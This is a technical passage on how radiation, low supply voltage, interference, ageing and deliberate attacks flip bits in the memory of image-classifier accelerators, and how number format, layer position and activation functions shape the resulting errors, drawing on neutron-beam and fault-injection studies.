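Errors also differ in how long they last. A transient fault spoils one calculation and disappears. A persistent fault, such as a flipped bit in a stored weight, lasts until the device rewrites the data. A permanent fault is physical damage, which rewriting can't repair. A soft error is a bit flip that leaves the hardware undamaged, and it can be transient or persistent, depending on what the bit was storing.

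| Cause | Where the errors fall | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Usually one bit, sometimes a few neighbours, at random | One calculation in an activation; until the next reload in a stored weight |
| Low supply voltage | Many bits, in places that differ between chips but stay the same within one | As long as the voltage stays low |
| Electrical interference | One or more of the bits in transit at that moment | One calculation, or until the next reload if the device stores the wrong value |
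| Ageing or defects | A cell, row or column, always the same one | Permanently, though some faults come and go |
| Deliberate interference | A few chosen bits, or many if the attacker lowers the voltage | Usually until the next reload |

### Particles from the sky and from the chip's package

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. At sea level, about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. When a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus in the chip, the collision produces charged fragments that leave a trail of loose charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects more than its critical charge, its bit flips. Alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's packaging have the same effect.

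The neutron flux roughly doubles with each kilometre of altitude, and upsets may be more than 300 times as frequent in an aircraft as at sea level. Altitude does not affect the alpha particles, which come from the chip's package.

A storage cell with smaller transistors needs less charge to flip, but it is also a smaller target and collects less charge. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* (Chatterjee, 2020) reports that the critical charge of one kind of storage cell halved between the 28 nm and 16 nm chip generations, yet errors per bit still fell. Errors per chip stayed roughly constant because the same area of silicon held more cells.

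The upset rate per bit has not fallen steadily. In *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*, Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) measured fewer upsets per bit at 3 nm than at 5 nm, after an increase from 7 nm to 5 nm. They also found that the upset rate at 3 nm depends exponentially on the supply voltage. Lowering the voltage to save energy therefore also makes particle upsets more likely.

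One strike can flip several neighbouring cells. Designers usually assign neighbouring cells to different words of memory, so a cluster of flips tends to damage one bit in each of several words.

### How often memory loses a bit

The usual unit for these rates is the FIT ("failure in time"), which is one failure per billion device-hours. Xilinx's *Device Reliability Report* (2022) gives the example of a million components running for 1,000 hours with five expected failures, which is 5 FIT. For memory, the rate is given per megabit (a million bits).

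AMD, which now owns Xilinx, measures upsets in the SRAM of its programmable chips by running them at various locations and correcting the results to New York City. These field rates leave out alpha particles, which AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists separately:

| Chip generation | Field rate (FIT per megabit) | Alpha particles (FIT per megabit) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 692 | – |
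| 40 nm | 213 | 120 |
| 28 nm | 42 to 72 | 45 |
| 20 nm | 58 | 16 |
| 16 nm | 15 | 7 |
| 7 nm | 15 | 2 |

The oral cancer classifier has 4.9 million parameters, which would take up 39.2 million bits as INT8. At 16 nm the two rates add up to 22 FIT per megabit, so the expected rate for the whole set of weights is

39.2 × 22 ≈ 860 FIT.

That is one flipped bit in about 130 years of continuous operation. Across a million devices, it is about 21 flipped bits a day.

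Older memory has upsets much more often. At the 65 nm field rate, one device would have an upset about every four years, and a million devices would have 27 an hour. Microcontrollers often use older memory than phones do, but they hold smaller networks. If the 442 KB of weight memory in the MAX78000 had the 40 nm rate of 333 FIT per megabit, it would have an upset roughly once a century.

These estimates are by analogy, since AMD's chips are neither phone chips nor microcontrollers. A phone also keeps much of its data in DRAM, a different kind of memory for which published error rates are scarce and vary widely. The calculation assumes that the weights stay in memory 24 hours a day. If an app loads its network for only one hour a day, the risk to that copy is a twenty-fourth as large.

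AMD's *Reliability Estimation* notes that soft error rates are so low that most designs include no protection against them. That is reasonable for a single camera. A company with a million devices in constant use should still expect several hundred damaged weights a month, though most may never change a label.

### Accelerators in a neutron beam

A chip in normal use can take a century to suffer an upset, so researchers put chips in front of a particle beam. In a typical set-up, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the natural flux. The experimenters kept errors below one per 1,000 runs of the program, because in normal use two particles would almost never disturb the same run.

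If N errors occur while Φ neutrons cross each square centimetre, the chip's cross-section is σ = N/Φ. It is an area, the size of the target that the chip effectively presents to the neutrons. The failure rate at sea level is then

FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹.

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested the Coral Edge TPU, Google's small INT8 accelerator. Their 241 hours of beam time matched the neutron exposure of about 30 million years at sea level. For the classifier ResNet-50, they measured a cross-section of about 19 × 10⁻⁹ cm². The formula gives about 250 FIT, while the paper reports 270. At either rate, one device would produce a wrong output about once every four or five centuries.

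These wrong outputs are silent data corruption, meaning the device doesn't crash or give a warning. An output counts as wrong if any of its 1,000 class scores changed, but only 0.11% of the wrong outputs changed the classification. The rate of wrong labels is therefore about 0.3 FIT, or two or three a year across a million devices running continuously.

This last figure is rough because it is based on very few label changes. If the 16 programs in the study had equal shares of the beam time, ResNet-50 would have produced about 4,000 wrong outputs, and only four or five of them would have changed the label. The beam also missed the small computer that controlled the accelerator, so the rate excludes errors in that computer's memory.

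Most of the errors were mild. In separate tests of single convolutions, more than half of the faulty outputs contained only one wrong value, and 91% of the errors were off by exactly one. The larger errors were powers of two, as expected from a single flipped bit.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2026), Coelho, Sadati and colleagues exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions and found that faults affected rectangular regions of a layer's output. Rech Junior's team had also seen such blocks, though less often than single wrong values. The newer study includes particles that are more typical of space, so its mix of faults may not match that of a phone on the ground. Its results are still a reason to doubt tests that only ever change one value.

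The error rate depends on the network as well as the chip. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two transformers on the same accelerator, one with 8 attention heads and one with 16. Attention heads are the units that relate different parts of an image. The larger transformer had 5.3 times the rate of silent errors. A single FIT figure for an accelerator is therefore of little use without the name of the network it was measured on.

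### A fault that outlasted the image

A proton test shows how a persistent fault appears in a classifier's outputs. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small classifier, ResNet-20, on a programmable chip whose main memory had no error correction. They fed it ten test images in random order, in blocks of 100 classifications, and reloaded the accelerator after each block.

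In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers still arrived at the normal pace of about one every 24 milliseconds, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed anything unusual. A memory test also found no errors, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

The wrong answers lasted less than a second only because the scheduled reload ended them. A camera that loads its network only at start-up might have kept reporting birds for days. The reload rewrote the accelerator's circuit settings, its local memory and the weights in main memory, so the experiment can't show which of these held the fault.

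Complete stops, which are easy to notice, were more common than wrong answers. Memon and colleagues recorded seven stops and two episodes of wrong answers. Recovering from a stop took anything from restarting the program to switching the power off and on.

### Lowering the voltage to save energy

The energy a memory uses per access is roughly proportional to the square of its supply voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that energy. But below a minimum safe voltage, V_min, memory cells begin to fail, starting with those that small manufacturing differences have made weakest. The bit error rate then rises exponentially as the voltage drops further.

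The curve used in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) comes from a 14 nm accelerator chip. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) explains the measurement, which covered 32 SRAM arrays of 4 KB each. A cell counted as failed if it returned a 1 after the test wrote a 0, or the reverse. *Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar measurement on a 22 nm chip for small connected devices. The program for that test ran from a separate memory that made no errors at any of the voltages, so it stayed intact.

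According to Stutz and colleagues, a network that could tolerate a bit error rate of 1% could use roughly 30% less SRAM energy. At that rate, 392,000 of the oral cancer classifier's 39.2 million bits would be wrong.

These errors look randomly placed on a map of the memory, but *BERRY* (2023) notes that at a given voltage the same cells fail on repeated reads and writes, so running the calculation again gives the same wrong answer. Lowering the voltage further adds new failures to the existing ones. Chips of the same design fail in different places. Stutz's team shows one chip with scattered failures and another with failures that line up along columns.

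*MATIC* (2017) reports that a tiny network for reading handwritten digits, run on a low-power accelerator after ordinary training, misread 9.4% of digits at 0.9 volts, 70.7% at 0.50 volts and 84.0% at 0.46 volts. Training the network to tolerate the memory's faults recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Manufacturers normally set the supply voltage above V_min with some margin, so a phone or microcontroller should have no errors of this kind. The exceptions are when its designers accept errors to save energy, or when a weak battery, heat or ageing uses up the margin. Raising the voltage makes the cells reliable again, and reloading the weights corrects any wrong values.

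### Interference, worn cells and attacks

A nearby motor switching on, a brief dip in the power supply or a strong radio pulse can change a signal on its way between memory and processor. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of electromagnetic pulses aimed at a commercial accelerator, notes that a disturbance affects whichever data is in transit at that moment, and that simulated bit flips in weights and activations can't reproduce this. Interference has no general FIT rate because the rate depends on the wiring, shielding and surroundings.

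Permanent failures are rarer than particle upsets, at least in tests of new chips. Xilinx lists 12 FIT per device for its 16 nm generation at a chip temperature of 55 °C. None of the chips in that test failed, so 12 is a statistical upper estimate. It is about a seventieth of the 860 FIT calculated above for soft errors in the weights. An old or overheated device could fail more often. Some weak DRAM cells lose their charge only occasionally, so they are hard to find with a single memory test.

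An attacker can flip bits on purpose by lowering the voltage or by running software that disturbs chosen cells in DRAM. A failure rate per hour is meaningless here because the attacker decides when and where the errors occur. A few well-chosen bit flips can do far more harm than the same number of random ones.

### What would produce a bit error rate of 0.00001

Many experiments flip each bit with the same small probability. At a bit error rate of 0.00001, about 392 of the classifier's 39.2 million bits are wrong at once.

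Particles can't plausibly cause 392 bit flips in the weights on the ground. At 860 FIT, that many flips would take about 52,000 years to accumulate if the weights were never reloaded. With 300 times the neutron upsets, as in an aircraft, it would still take about 250 years.

Memory running below V_min can easily reach this rate, since the measured curve extends to 1% and the designer chooses the voltage. A physical defect can come close too. In an SRAM array of 512 rows by 64 columns, one dead column affects 512 bits, of which about half would hold the right value by chance. The other 256 or so would be errors, all in one 4 KB block. If each row holds eight weights, the errors would also be in the same bit position of every weight they damage. This may affect the network quite differently from 256 errors spread over all its layers.

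Random bit flips at a rate of 0.00001 or above imitate low-voltage memory, as long as the same bits stay faulty from one image to the next. To imitate a particle strike on a phone, a test should flip one stored bit, or a small cluster, in an otherwise correct network. One flipped bit among 39.2 million is a rate of only 0.000000026.

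## What a flipped bit does inside the network

One flipped bit can change a weight by less than rounding already did, or make it far larger than any number the network normally computes. The effect depends on the bit's position, the number format, and how many later calculations use the damaged value.

### One weight in two formats

An FP32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A trained weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, and FP32 stores its exponent as −5 + 127 = 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

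In INT8 with a quantisation range from −0.5 to 0.5, one step is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. The device stores a weight of about 0.05 as 13, or 00001101. Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 13 into −115, a weight of about −0.45.

| Format | Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Sign | −0.05 |
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
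| FP32 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| FP32 | Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 |
| FP32 | Top fraction bit | 0.034 |
| FP32 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.05, with a change of 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| INT8 | Top bit | −0.45 |
| INT8 | Second bit | 0.30 |
| INT8 | Third bit | 0.18 |
| INT8 | Lowest bit | 0.047 |

Most bit flips in an FP32 weight are harmless, and even one that sets the weight to nearly zero rarely matters. Almost all the danger comes from the top exponent bit, which is 0 in every weight with magnitude below 1. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. In the 16-bit format FP16, the same flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, turning 0.05 into about 3,277. That is still large enough to outweigh every other term in a sum, and the flip is just as likely per weight as in FP32.

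### Why the range matters more than the number of bits

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error of a weight when each of its bits flips independently with probability p. In a B-bit integer, flipping bit k (counting from zero) changes the value by 2ᵏ up or down, a squared change of 4ᵏ. When p is small, two flips in the same weight are rare, so the expected squared error is close to

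p × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1)) = p(4^B − 1)/3.

If each bit of a stored INT8 integer q flips independently with probability p, the expected squared error is about 21,845p, measured in squared quantization steps. The top bit contributes three quarters of this. The exact formula is 21,845p(1 − p) + p²(1 + 2q)². The second term arises because bit flips slightly shift the average value, and it is negligible at the error rates that matter here.

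In this form, each additional bit seems to make the error four times worse. But a longer integer also has a finer step. If the range runs from −R to R, one step is about R/2^(B−1), and converting to real units gives

p × (4^B − 1)/3 × R²/4^(B−1) ≈ 4pR²/3.

The expected squared error in a weight doesn't depend on its number of bits. A 16-bit weight has twice as many bits to flip as an 8-bit one, but the average flip causes half as much squared error. Halving the range of the weights, however, cuts the expected squared error to a quarter, which is why some training methods clip the weights.

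For R = 0.5 and p = 0.00001, bit flips cause a root-mean-square error of 0.0018. Rounding to 8 bits causes an error of about 0.0011, so the two are of similar size across the whole network. But the error from bit flips is concentrated in a few weights instead of being spread over all of them like the error from rounding.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, reached the same result for activations and checked it on two ImageNet classifiers, VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18. When the INT8 and INT16 versions had the same range and a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, the errors inside the networks were about equal in size. When they widened the range, the errors grew almost in proportion, although accuracy without flips stayed steady over a wide span of ranges. They use this to explain why accuracy fell sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in one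 earlier study but only above 10⁻⁵ in another, a gap they attribute mainly to different quantisation settings.

Among integer formats with the same range, the formula gives no advantage to a shorter one, which doesn't fit well with the claim by Bacellar and colleagues that lower precision is itself more resilient. The shorter format is at a slight disadvantage if R is the largest positive integer times the step, as in LiteRT's rules for weights, because the factor 4/3 then becomes 1.35 at 8 bits and 1.73 at 4 bits. The claim does hold for integers compared with floating-point numbers, because integers have no exponent.

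Binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1, suggest that a tighter range may explain much of the resilience that people credit to low precision. A flip changes a binary weight by 2, so the expected squared error is 4p, three times the figure for a longer integer with R = 1. But every binary weight is as large as the range allows, so the error is only 4p times the mean squared weight. In an INT8 layer with bell-shaped weights and a range of four standard deviations, it is about 21p times the mean squared weight. A short format has few steps, so its range usually fits more tightly around the bulk of the weights.

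Experiments that inject a single flip can favour 8-bit values over 4-bit ones, because the average squared error from a flip is twice as large at 4 bits. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, cite such a test on the activations of two small classifiers. The loss was negligible at 8 bits and around 10% at 4 bits.

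### Flips in scales, zero points and biases

The formula covers a single stored weight. A flip in a shared scale or zero point can distort a whole channel or layer. Bacellar and colleagues write the output of a neuron as

y = S × Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − Z),

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ are the stored integers, S is the scale and Z is the zero point.

A flip in the zero point Z shifts all the weights in the same direction. Suppose the step is 0.004 and the layer has 2,304 inputs that average 0.5. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the output by about 0.26 on average, and flipping the top bit of Z changes it by about 590. LiteRT avoids this for weights by fixing their zero point at 0.

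A flip in S rescales the whole sum. If S is an FP32 number, flipping even the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves every output that uses S. For a scale of 0.004, 11 of the 32 bits change the value by more than 20%: the sign, all eight exponent bits and the top two fraction bits. A quantised network limits outputs to the 8-bit range, so an enormous scale fills a channel with zeros and maximum values rather than infinities. Integer-only programs usually replace S with an integer multiplier and a shift, so bit flips have different effects there.

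Bacellar and colleagues consider flips in the scale rare because a layer has far more weight bits than scale bits. That is true for a scale shared by a whole layer, and for a large filter with its own scale. A standard 3-by-3 filter over 256 channels has 18,432 bits of weights, so a 32-bit scale is 0.17% of the total. But a 3-by-3 depthwise filter has only nine weights. Its scale takes up 32 of its 104 bits, so about 31% of random flips in that filter hit the scale. Depthwise filters hold a small part of a network's weights, but the whole-layer calculation underestimates the risk from their scales.

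Biases are another weak point, because integer programs often store them in 32 bits. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that one random flip in ResNet18's few 32-bit parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median drop for a flip in its 8-bit weights was 0. In the networks they tested, the 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits.

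How far a flip shifts a bias also depends on the bit's position. The step of a bias is the weight step times the activation step. With a weight step of 0.004 and activations between 0 and 6, the bias step is 0.004 × 6/255, or about 0.000094. Flipping bit 9 shifts the bias by about 0.05, or two activation steps. Flipping bit 16 shifts it by 6.2, more than the entire activation range, and flips in higher bits shift it further. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found a similar pattern in a network that labels every pixel of an image. Flips below bit 9 of a bias caused no errors, those below bit 13 caused very few, and those above bit 16 caused large errors on average. Flips in the 8-bit weights had little effect, except in the first layer.

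### Number formats under random flips

Bacellar and colleagues tested their theory by flipping parameter bits at rates from 10⁻⁸ to 1, with about 100 trials at each rate. Their standard network was small and fully connected (every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next), with one hidden layer of 256 units, FP32 weights and ReLU activation. They varied one property at a time: number format, width, depth, activation function, or sparsity (the share of weights set to zero).

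In one theoretical analysis, binary weights are the most resilient to bit flips, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale and zero point, and floating-point numbers. The accompanying experiments left out plain integers, which were not accurate enough even without flips. Averaged over the datasets, FP32 and FP16 networks fell to random guessing at an error rate of around 0.00001, while binary networks stayed usable up to about 0.001. Integer networks tolerated much higher error rates than floating-point ones.

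The other tests mostly agreed with the theory. Networks with ReLU failed first, and those with a step function, which outputs only one of two values, lasted longest. Deeper networks, with up to six layers, failed sooner than shallow ones. Networks with at least 90% of their weights set to zero did better than dense ones of the same file size. This may be partly because sparse files have fewer vulnerable bits, since they use some of their space to record where the remaining weights belong.

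Bacellar and colleagues say they used MLPerf Tiny, a standard set of tests for very small devices, and list its image tasks as MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing). But the official list, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, gives CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and person detection in pictures from the COCO collection. The two non-image datasets, for spoken keywords and machine sounds, match the official list. The experiments therefore don't cover colour photographs, and most of them don't involve convolutions.

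Bacellar and colleagues also treated bit flips as independent of one another. They note that stuck cells, failed memory lines and bursts could damage many related weights at once, in which case their formulas would underestimate the error. Low-voltage memory whose failures line up in columns is one such case.

### Why the wider networks failed sooner

On MNIST, at a bit error rate of 0.00001, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units lost little. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to bias accumulation. The average change that flips make to a weight is not quite zero, and these averages add up to a drift proportional to the number of weights feeding a neuron.

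This explanation has two problems. First, widening the hidden layer adds inputs only to the ten output units. Each hidden unit still has 784 inputs, one per pixel. Second, the squared drift is proportional to p², while the random part of the squared error is proportional to p, so the drift contributes at most about pn times as much as the random part. With p = 0.00001 and n = 1,024, that is about 1%.

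A simple count of the dangerous bits explains the result better. Each FP32 weight has one top exponent bit, and a wider network has more weights:

| Hidden units | Parameters | Expected top-exponent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50,890 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 203,530 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 814,090 | 8.1 |

If the program stores blank pixels as zeros, about one in ten of these flips ruins the classification of a given picture. Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, where each one multiplies a single pixel. About four fifths of the pixels in an MNIST picture are blank, and even an enormous weight contributes nothing when its pixel is zero. For the remaining pixels, if the original weight was negative, the enormous result is negative too, and ReLU replaces it with zero.

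By this estimate, flips would ruin about 5%, 18% and 55% of the pictures at the three widths. The estimate includes no accumulated drift, and it is close to what Bacellar and colleagues measured at 64 and 1,024 units. It depends on how they prepared the pixels, which the paper does not specify. Repeating the test with INT8 weights, or with the top exponent bit protected, would show whether width itself has any effect. For now, the result is weak evidence that an INT8 classifier should have narrow layers.

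### Lookup tables in place of weights

Bacellar and colleagues' most resilient networks use small lookup tables, with one bit per entry, instead of conventional weights. Each table uses K bits from the previous layer as an address and outputs the bit stored there. A table with six inputs has 2⁶ = 64 entries. In the last layer, each table's output counts as a vote for a class, and the network picks the class with the most votes. Training sets the entries directly by estimating how changing each one would affect the network's error.

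A flip in one of these tables changes the table's output for only one of the 64 possible addresses, while a flipped weight changes the sum for every picture in which its input is not zero. The table's output is also always 0 or 1, so an error cannot grow as it passes through the network.

Lookup-table networks tolerated bit errors far better than any network with weights. At a bit error rate of 0.001, FP32 and FP16 networks lost about 62% of their accuracy on average, while the lookup-table networks lost almost none. Bacellar and colleagues then compared lookup-table and convolutional networks at much higher error rates. The floating-point convolutional networks had fallen to chance accuracy by a rate of 0.01, and the binary ones did so at slightly higher rates. The lookup-table networks lost about 2% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.2, and fell to chance only at 0.5.

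Voting explains why the decline is gradual. If each final vote flips with probability p, the expected vote gap between two classes shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, so 80% of the gap remains at p = 0.1 and 60% at p = 0.2. With enough votes, the class that was ahead usually stays ahead. The gap disappears at p = 0.5 and reverses above that, and at p = 1 a network with one layer ranks the classes backwards. Networks with an even number of layers partly recover when every bit is wrong, because inverted inputs and inverted tables tend to cancel, but no working device would have that many errors.

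Lookup-table networks are also very small. The one for MNIST is 6 KB, compared with 795 KB for the FP32 network, so at p = 0.001 it has about 49 wrong bits and the FP32 network about 6,500. Particles also hit a smaller memory less often, an advantage that a comparison at equal p doesn't account for. However, Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are both much easier to classify than phone photographs.

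### Flips in activations and in the arithmetic

A flipped activation affects only the current image. A flip during the arithmetic can be even briefer, but it can do more damage if it hits a wide register. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated flips in the registers of an INT8 accelerator. Flips in its 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted label, but flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed it in up to about 25% of cases for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

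The gap comes from the conversion back to 8 bits. With the step sizes used above for biases, one output step equals about 250 accumulator steps. A flip in any of the accumulator's eight lowest bits therefore changes the output by at most one step. A flip in any of the 16 highest bits moves the sum by more than the whole output range, so the output jumps to its upper or lower limit. An accumulator also holds its sum for many cycles, which gives a particle more time to hit it.

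How often a flipped bit changes the label also depends on the network and the task. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, the highest rate of changed labels was about 2.5% on the digits in MNIST and 30% on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. LeNet's accuracy is 98.6% on MNIST but only 70.8% on CIFAR-10. Jonckers and colleagues think smaller shifts in LeNet's scores can change the label on CIFAR-10.

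### How the error spreads

In a convolution layer with a K-by-K window and an H-by-H grid in each output channel, a wrong weight can change all H² activations in one output channel, while a wrong input activation can change a K-by-K patch in every output channel.

Huang and colleagues calculate the resulting error relative to the normal size of the layer's outputs. If the flip changes a value by r times the typical size of the weights or activations in that layer, the root-mean-square error is

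r / (K√(C_in × C_out)) for a weight, and r / (H√C_in) for an activation.

With a 3-by-3 window, 256 input channels and 256 output channels, the weight flip gives r/768 for any grid size. The activation flip gives r/512 on a 32-by-32 grid and r/128 on an 8-by-8 grid. Activation flips therefore matter more in late layers, where the grids are small. A depthwise layer confines the error from a wrong activation to nine outputs in the same channel, but the pointwise layer that follows spreads it to all channels at those nine positions.

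According to Huang and colleagues, the error then changes little relative to the signal, because each layer multiplies both by roughly the same factor. When they injected flips into different layers of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, the relative error stayed within a small range from layer to layer.

This seems to contradict Bacellar and colleagues' finding that deeper networks fail sooner. Their model of depth is

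e_L² = ν(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L−1))),

where e_L² is the mean squared error after L layers, ν is the error that flips add in each layer, and λ is the factor by which a layer amplifies earlier errors. If λ is below 1 the total levels off, and if it is above 1 the total grows exponentially. If λ equals 1, which is closest to what Huang and colleagues observed, the total grows in proportion to L. Four times as many layers would then double the root-mean-square error. The two findings are compatible. A single error does not grow with depth, but at a given bit error rate, a deeper network has more places for errors to start.

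The number of classes also matters, because the correct class must score higher than every other class. Huang and colleagues turned ImageNet into tasks with 2 to 1,000 classes and found that accuracy fell faster when there were more classes.

### What ReLU, bounded activations and pooling hide

ReLU hides any error that makes a negative sum more negative, and it limits the damage when an error turns a positive sum negative by outputting zero. It does not limit large positive errors. If an FP32 weight becomes 1.7 × 10³⁷ and its input is 1, ReLU passes 1.7 × 10³⁷ to the next layer, while ReLU6 caps the output at 6. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) also states that ReLU6 can greatly reduce the impact of very large errors. ReLU6 helps less in an INT8 network because the format already limits each activation, though designers can tighten that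 limit further.

ReLU can hide a bit error that occurs before it, but not one in its stored output. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) makes this distinction between the registers just before and just after ReLU.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so an error in a smaller value has no effect unless it makes that value the largest. Average pooling over four values passes on every error at a quarter of its size. In Jonckers and colleagues' simulation of LeNet on MNIST, almost 18% of flips in the max-pooling registers of the smallest accelerator changed the final scores, but hardly any changed the label.

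*Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports the largest set of measurements, about 825 million runs of an INT8 LeNet on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with one bit flipped per run. The predicted label stayed the same in 99.85% of runs, and accuracy fell only from 98.05% to 97.99%. Flips turned a correct label into a wrong one in 0.10% of runs and a wrong label into the correct one in 0.04%.

Only about 2% of the pictures had a wrong label before the flip, so a flip was about 20 times as likely to correct a given wrong label as to spoil a given correct one. The likely reason is that misclassified pictures tend to have close scores, whose order a small error can reverse. Users can't rely on this effect because nobody controls where the flips occur.

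*Edge AI Trustworthiness* also reports that most of the harmful flips in activations moved the stored integer closer to zero, although earlier studies had blamed flips that make values larger. The paper traces this to an unusual version of ReLU, whose lowest output is −128 instead of 0, in code modelled on Google's TensorFlow Lite.

Measured in real values, the harmful flips in LeNet probably also mostly make activations larger, as the earlier studies found. TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, often uses −128 as the zero point after a ReLU, so a stored −128 represents a real value of zero. If the LeNet code does the same, a flip from −128 to 0 raises an inactive unit to the middle of its range, which is about 3 for activations between 0 and 6. A protection that pushes damaged values towards zero should therefore use the real zero, not the integer 0.

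### Which layers are most sensitive

Activations are most sensitive to bit flips in the last layers. In the LeNet tests, flips in the final scores turned 10.4% of the labels from correct to wrong, compared with 0.2% or less for flips in the outputs of the pooling layers. No ReLU or pooling step comes after the final scores to mask an error. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) gives the same reason for its finding that transient faults do more harm closer to the output.

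The first layer's weights are often a weak point because there are few of them and they affect everything that later layers receive. In LeNet, a flip in a first-layer weight reduced accuracy to 97.86% on average, compared with 98.04% for a flip in a weight anywhere in the network. The segmentation study also found its critical weights in the first layer. But LeNet's last layer was sensitive too, especially its biases, so protecting only the first layer may not be enough.

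A layer can be sensitive to bit flips but add little to the overall risk because it holds few bits. Flips in LeNet's final scores are harmful, but there are only ten scores, or 80 bits, so random flips hit them very rarely. Most of the network's bits are in weights where a single flip has little effect.

### When the fault lasts

The good results for single flips apply to faults that damage one stored value. Porsia and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a small processor's multiplier, which performs every multiplication in the network's convolutions. They tried 1,174 faults one at a time, each holding a single wire in the circuit at 0 or 1.

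Faults from a defective circuit, rather than soft errors, lowered MobileNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to an average of 17.9%, and MobileNetV2's from 90.6% to an average of 16.9%. Most faults either lowered accuracy slightly or reduced the network to random guessing. INT8 gave no real protection because each multiplication could add a new error. A processor with such a fault would probably make mistakes in other programs too.

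### Clustered errors from an electromagnetic pulse

Electromagnetic pulses damage memory in a different way from random single flips. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested four image classifiers in four number formats. For each test, one piece of the network's stored parameters, up to 4 MB in size, contained errors from a pulse. The errors came in regular clusters, and many affected whole bytes. The ResNets with FP32 or FP16 weights fell close to random guessing, which on ImageNet is 0.1%, wherever the damaged piece was. The results for the other networks depended on the format and on the part of the network:

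| Network and format | No damage | Damage near the input | Damage in the middle | Damage near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

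The FP16 result near the output comes from a smaller piece, of only 1.4 MB.

INT8 did best overall, and Breier and colleagues recommend it. They attribute its advantage over floating-point formats to the limited range of integers. The type of damage probably also helped. Many bytes changed to all ones, or to all ones except the last bit. In FP32, four bytes of all ones are not a valid number, and four bytes of the other pattern represent about −1.7 × 10³⁸. In INT8, the same two bytes represent −1 and −2, which are among the stored values closest to zero. The pulse therefore set many INT8 weights to almost zero, whereas random flips would often have changed the top bit.

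This may also explain why INT4 did worse than INT8. A weight of −1 is about 1/7 the size of the largest weight in INT4, compared with 1/127 in INT8. Each damaged piece also covered twice as much of the INT4 network, because 4 MB holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the two formats would perform with the same share of damaged weights.

VGG-11's resistance to damage in the middle is unlikely to carry over to a lightweight classifier. Most of VGG-11's 133 million parameters are in one fully connected layer, and a 4 MB piece holds only about 4% of that layer's INT8 weights. MobileNetV2 takes up 3.4 MB in INT8, so one damaged piece of that size could cover the whole network, including the layers near the input, where every network in the table failed.

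## How noise tests and bit-flip tests are designed

The harm from a pixel error or a bit flip can vary widely with details the tester chooses, such as whether noise is added before or after resizing, or how many images the classifier processes with a damaged weight. Two tests with the same noise level or bit error rate may therefore not be comparable.

### Where the noise goes in, and how much

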